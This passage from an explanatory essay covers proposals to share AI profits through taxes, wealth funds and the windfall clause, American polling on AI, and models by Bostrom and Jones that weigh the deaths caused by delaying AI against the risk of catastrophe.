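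Another argument for taxing capital more is that the present system encourages automation. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that American taxes took 25% to 34% of income from labour but only about 5% of income from equipment and software. A company can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a slightly less efficient machine. Equalising the two rates would discourage so-so automation without penalising AI in particular.

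AI companies have made their own proposals. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It also suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on corporate income, and possibly taxes related to automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei has said that a lasting fall in demand for workers would probably require long-term income support, such as a universal basic income paid for by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants the government to send cheques for a "universal high income".

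Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the level of unemployment. At 5% unemployment, it proposes letting more people open government-backed investment accounts and hold a wider range of assets in them. A 2025 American law already puts $1,000 in such an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the time the child is 18. This is a very slow way to reach households, and it excludes everyone born before 2025. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income, since people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse.

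*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company that earned 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion. Making the commitment costs companies little today because none earns close to $2.4 trillion, but it would also pay out almost nothing unless a company became enormously profitable.

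| Scheme and assumption | Money per year | Shared among | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, paying 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | Americans | $1,023 |
| The same fund, if companies pay dividends of 0.5% | $35 billion | Americans | $102 |
| A 3% tax on $200 billion of AI sales | $6 billion | Americans | $18 |
| Windfall clause, one company earning 2% of world output | $251 billion | Everyone in the world | $30 |

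Once a law is in place, payments can be quick. The United States began sending pandemic cheques in April 2020, about two weeks after Congress approved them. Agreeing on the law takes longer, and a fund also needs time to build up its assets.

### Incentives, tax competition and durability

ITIF argues that companies invest in risky research only because they expect large profits, which also have to cover the projects that fail. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-five chance of earning $60 billion. It returns $12 billion on average, so it is worth trying. If the government takes half of the earnings, the average return falls to $6 billion and the company drops the project. But if the government also pays half of the cost, the company spends $5 billion to get $6 billion on average, and the project is still worthwhile. A tax that fully refunds losses therefore discourages investment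 much less than one that only takes from successful projects. A one-time tax on existing shares can't discourage investments that companies have already made, though it can discourage new ones if investors expect another such tax.

Companies can also move their profits to countries with lower taxes. Sanders's bill has rules against moving offshore, but such rules are hard to enforce for software and patents. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main parts. Taxes on data centres or on sales to local customers are harder to escape because companies can't easily move their buildings or customers to another country.

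Even a popular scheme can shrink. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that lawmakers could set the amount each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. The state constitution protects the fund but not the payments. Corporate promises may be weaker still. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company instead.

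Bunn and Muresiano (2026), of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, note that many commentators already want major tax changes although nobody knows how AI will reshape the economy. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that adjust automatically. A tax on profits, for example, raises little if AI companies earn little, and a lot if they earn what their investors hope.

### Countries without AI companies

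Most countries have no large AI company to tax, and their people would get nothing from Sanders's fund or from American basic income. If the fund's $350 billion a year were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get about $42 a year, which would matter much more to people in Malawi than in the United States. American politicians are unlikely to propose sharing the money this way. Of the schemes above, only the windfall clause is meant to benefit the whole world, and it depends on companies adopting it voluntarily.

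These countries can still gain from lower prices and free chatbots where people have phones and electricity. But some could lose income. The Philippines has well over a million workers in call centres and similar services, mostly for foreign clients. If an American bank replaces its workers in Manila with AI, they lose their wages and the savings go to the bank's customers or shareholders.

A government can tax sales of foreign AI services, but this raises little money. If a country's 50 million people spent a total of $500 million a year on these services, a 3% tax would raise $15 million, or 30 cents per person. Such a tax can also provoke the United States. In 2025, Canada dropped its digital services tax to restart trade talks with the US.

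Countries with savings can do better by buying shares. Norway has no leading AI company, but its oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia has been its largest holding. Norwegians will therefore share in AI profits wherever companies earn them. Poor countries could in principle do the same, but most have debts rather than savings, so their people will depend mainly on cheaper products and on what other governments choose to give.

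## What delayed benefits mean for public support and the pace of AI

Few people have had a drug, a pay rise or a dividend they could trace to AI, and many will wait years for one. The wait may reduce public support for AI. It also matters to the debate over how fast companies should build more powerful systems, because a slower pace could mean that some people die before new treatments arrive.

### What Americans tell pollsters

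Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited. The 2026 poll covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, Pew Research Center, 2026).

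Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In a May YouGov poll of 1,549 adult citizens (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 71% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (YouGov, 2026). Of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, in *Americans and AI 2026*). The polls probably differ because 16% told Pew they weren't sure, whereas YouGov's three figures already add up to 100%. Without the unsure, Pew's 63% would be 75%.

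In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance of positive to negative views among the subjects in the poll.

AI experts and the public see AI very differently. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam described surveys of more than 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts. In the surveys, 56% of the public were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Only 13% of the public would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 51% of the experts. Nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of Americans said they did.

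The public accepts some uses of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults use chatbots, and 61% of those users think chatbots make them more productive. Yam says people are fairly open to AI that develops medicines or forecasts the weather, but much less open to AI that gives advice about love or religion.

### Near costs and distant benefits

One explanation for the low support is that AI's harms are near and visible while its benefits are distant and spread out. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* predicts that the economic gains will be general and the pains local. A translator who loses her job to AI knows it at once, but someone whose cancer an AI-designed drug will cure in 2038 doesn't yet know that she will benefit.

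Some polls fit this explanation. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites one in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. But if costs that people had already felt were the main cause, they should see AI as a risk to themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. In it, 48.6% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought so for themselves. About a quarter expected large benefits, whether for society or for themselves.

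The timing of public concern also doesn't match AI's effect on phone and electricity prices. In Pew's polls, concern rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out and before AI had much effect on either price. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while those costs have become more visible.

Fear for jobs fits the evidence better, especially among the young. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, although they are among the heaviest users of chatbots and so already get more of the direct benefits than most people. They are also the group most likely to be looking for a first job. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026 among adults under 30, and from 64% to 71% among all adults. Most people expect this harm but have not felt it.

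Distrust probably matters too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. People who distrust both have little reason to believe a promise of cures and dividends in ten years. Comparing countries is a rough test of this, because AI's cures are no closer elsewhere than in America. In a 2025 international survey, 59% expected AI to do more good than harm, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). The Irish Times reports that Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than people in any of the 29 other countries surveyed trusted theirs. This suggests that distrust lowers support, though countries also differ in how fast incomes are growing and how many data centres they have.

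Many of Yam's interviewees also feared that AI would weaken people's creativity and relationships, or that nobody would be able to control it, and no cure would relieve those fears. She contrasts this with the internet. In a 1999 Pew poll, 62% liked having access to so much information. People who disliked the internet could stay offline, but opting out of AI is harder when an employer or a search engine adopts it for them.

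Delayed benefits therefore help explain why so few people are enthusiastic about AI, but not why so many are worried. Earlier cures would probably raise the share of people who are mostly excited above 9%. They would do less to reassure people who fear losing their jobs or doubt they could afford the cures.

The wording of survey questions also affects how much support they find. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) asked people to choose between two statements. The first said AI has "tremendous potential" for advances that will improve their lives, and the second said it seriously threatens their quality of life through job losses, loss of privacy or abuse of data. In 2026, 43% chose the first and 49% the second, compared with about 52% and 33% in 2020. The second statement names three harms, while the first names no particular benefit. More people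 might have chosen the first if it had mentioned a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but the wording can't explain the change since 2020 because it stayed the same.

### How low support could slow the benefits

Opposition has already delayed the construction of data centres. Developers cancelled a record number of American projects in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, Axios reports, and analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". Fewer data centres would mean slower or more expensive chatbots and less computing power for research. A drug already in a Phase 3 trial would hardly be affected, because the remaining wait is for trial results.

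Distrust could do more harm to medicine by making patients unwilling to share their records. Software then couldn't search those records for undiagnosed rare diseases or for people who could join a trial. In Pew's February poll, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Public funding, which trials of cheap old drugs depend on heavily, is also vulnerable. Eom and colleagues found that 61% of Americans support research involving AI, but only 46.5% support federal funding for it.

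Low support and slow delivery can reinforce each other. If voters oppose the spending that would bring treatments sooner, fewer people will have benefited by the next election. Even people who benefit may not credit AI. For example, a family that leaves home a day earlier because AI improved a hurricane forecast will probably thank the forecasters.

Opposition can also reduce the problems people object to. If protests force a company to pay for the power lines its data centre needs, the neighbours' electricity bills rise less, and the neighbours have less reason to object to the next data centre.

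### Bostrom's case against waiting

If better medicine could save lives, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. It could also kill everyone, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

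His simplest model counts only people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so live for about 1,400 more years. If the chance of catastrophe is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If medicine extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

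Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying now for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. The model treats each extra year as equally valuable, and it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models relax both assumptions. In one, safety research reduces the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

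where *p* is the risk if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
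|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the model, the longest waits are justified when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. But with research cutting the risk by 10% a year, launching is still the better choice in the model once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

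The best wait before deploying superintelligence is usually longer if people care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the one before. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to test. He therefore suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

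His model assumes a constant annual death rate of 1 in 40, which pushes his answers towards haste. That rate would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the model implies.

### The long-term view

Bostrom (2003) reached nearly the opposite conclusion when he counted future people as well. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that if humanity could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk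 by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that scale, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

The two papers are consistent, because the 2003 paper made an exception for anyone whose duties are mainly to existing people. Such a person must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive. The papers reach different conclusions because they differ on whose lives count, so better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle the disagreement.

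### Why longer lives count for more than higher incomes

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, when the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the 10% gain. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times yearly consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the limit would be five times, so it would be best not to start.

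If using the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, how long people should use it depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% risk of extinction.

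In one version of Jones's model, the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly. Wellbeing in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. Wellbeing is therefore 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and could never exceed 7 however rich people became. Even unlimited wealth would raise each year's wellbeing by only a sixth, while living twice as long would give people twice as many years.

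Jones's second model compares these gains directly. It assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. It also assumes that AI brings a single risk of extinction at the start.

| What AI brings, if there is no catastrophe | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% |
| Half the death rate, with growth still 2% | 26% |
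| Half the death rate and growth of 10% | 29% |

The third figure comes from applying Jones's formula to a case he doesn't report. Longer lives matter so much because they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Both change how likely a person is to be alive. Extra consumption, by contrast, is worth less as people get richer.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower all four figures. His model also leaves out safety research. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause was best in some cases.

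These results also depend on how quickly and widely treatments are delivered, because Jones assumes that everyone's death rate falls as soon as AI arrives. The 29% in the last row would drop to about 23% if the treatments took 20 years to arrive, and to about 19% if they arrived immediately but reached only half of people.

### How much a delay to AI delays treatment

The cost-of-delay argument needs one more number. If AI arrives a year later, treatments arrive *k* years later. Bostrom's model assumes that *k* is 1. Suppose AI-based medicine would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, or 6.2 million a year. The lives lost to a one-year delay would be

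- 6.2 million × 1 = 6.2 million, if *k* = 1
- 6.2 million × 0.3 = about 1.9 million, if *k* = 0.3

Long trials alone don't reduce *k*. If a drug needs ten years of testing, designing it a year later means approving it a year later, so *k* is still 1. But *k* falls when something else would have delayed the treatment anyway. Suppose AI could get a gene therapy through its trials by 2035, but hospitals won't be able to give it until 2038. If the AI is a year late, the therapy is ready in 2036 and patients still get it in 2038, so *k* is zero. If seven in ten treatments faced a bottleneck like this and the rest had a *k* of 1, the average would be 0.3. A queue for places in trials has a similar effect, because a drug that joins a year later may spend a year less waiting.

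AI raises *k* if it can remove these bottlenecks. If AI would also have helped the hospitals get ready by 2035, delaying it delays both the therapy and the hospitals, and patients lose the full year. Amodei expects AI to speed up trials and plan vaccination campaigns, so he should think *k* is high. Narayanan and Kapoor should think it is low, because they think most of the limits lie outside AI. *k* could even be more than 1 if a pause led investors to abandon projects that would take years to restart.

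When *k* is lower, waiting does less harm. In Bostrom's model, it is worth launching when the risk has fallen to roughly *km*₀/(*km*₀ + *r*). For a system that starts with a 50% risk, which research cuts by 10% a year, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.3 reduces the acceptable risk from 19% to under 7% and lengthens the best wait from about nine years to about 19. This assumes that treatments would have come at least 14 years after an immediate launch, since they can't arrive before the AI does. Using today's real death rate instead of the model's would lower the acceptable risk by about as much, even with *k* at 1.

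Nobody has measured *k*, and it surely differs between treatments. It is probably close to 1 for an AI tool that reads scans in hospitals already equipped to use it, and much lower for a transplant-based therapy in a country with few transplant centres.

### Faster AI, or slower AI with faster trials

People who want faster AI development can point out that even a *k* of 0.3 means a great many deaths. They also doubt that a pause would make anyone safer. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI might leap ahead dangerously when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

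People who want to slow down the most advanced AI reply that a very small gain in safety would make up for the deaths caused by delay. The world has about 8.3 billion people. If a one-year delay leads to 6.2 million deaths, it still saves lives on balance among people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. With *k* at 0.3, the threshold is 0.02 points. Even if AI would have prevented every death that year, the thresholds would be only 0.75 and 0.22 points. This reply is strong if a year of delay makes AI safer, but it fails if the pause backfires in the ways Bostrom describes. The calculation also gives every life equal weight, although most people who die each year are old. Bostrom would object that rejuvenation could give each of them centuries more life.

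The same side argues that patients would gain more from reforming trials than from racing to build AI. Suppose a government delays advanced AI by a year but also cuts a year from the testing of every drug. With *k* at 0.3, treatments would arrive 0.7 years sooner than with neither change. With *k* at 1, they would arrive at the same time. But the government could reform trials without delaying AI and gain the full year. Reform is worth doing either way, so it can help offset a delay but isn't a reason for one.

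Specialised tools offer a better argument for slowing down. AlphaFold can help a chemist design a drug, but it can't run a company or break into a computer network. If tools like it provided most of the medical gains, people would lose far less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this. He writes that if people could be confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Supporters of faster development can reply that specialised tools have mostly improved the early stages of research, while the larger delays come later. A system able to plan trials, negotiate with hospitals and organise factories would have to be much more general, and so harder to keep safe.

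The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient chooses whether to have an operation, but nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence. Only 2% of Americans think AI is moving too slowly. Bostrom argues that people who are old or ill should want superintelligence sooner, since they have the least time to wait. Yet Americans aged 65 and over are the most worried age group in Pew's June poll, where 59% of them said they were more concerned than excited. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom answers that older people may disagree with him about the size of the risk, or may put their grandchildren first.

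Both sides could support faster trials, but they would disagree more strongly if that effort succeeded. Once trials and hospitals no longer delayed treatments, more treatments would depend only on progress in AI. *k* would rise towards 1, and each further year of delay to AI would lead to more deaths than it does today.
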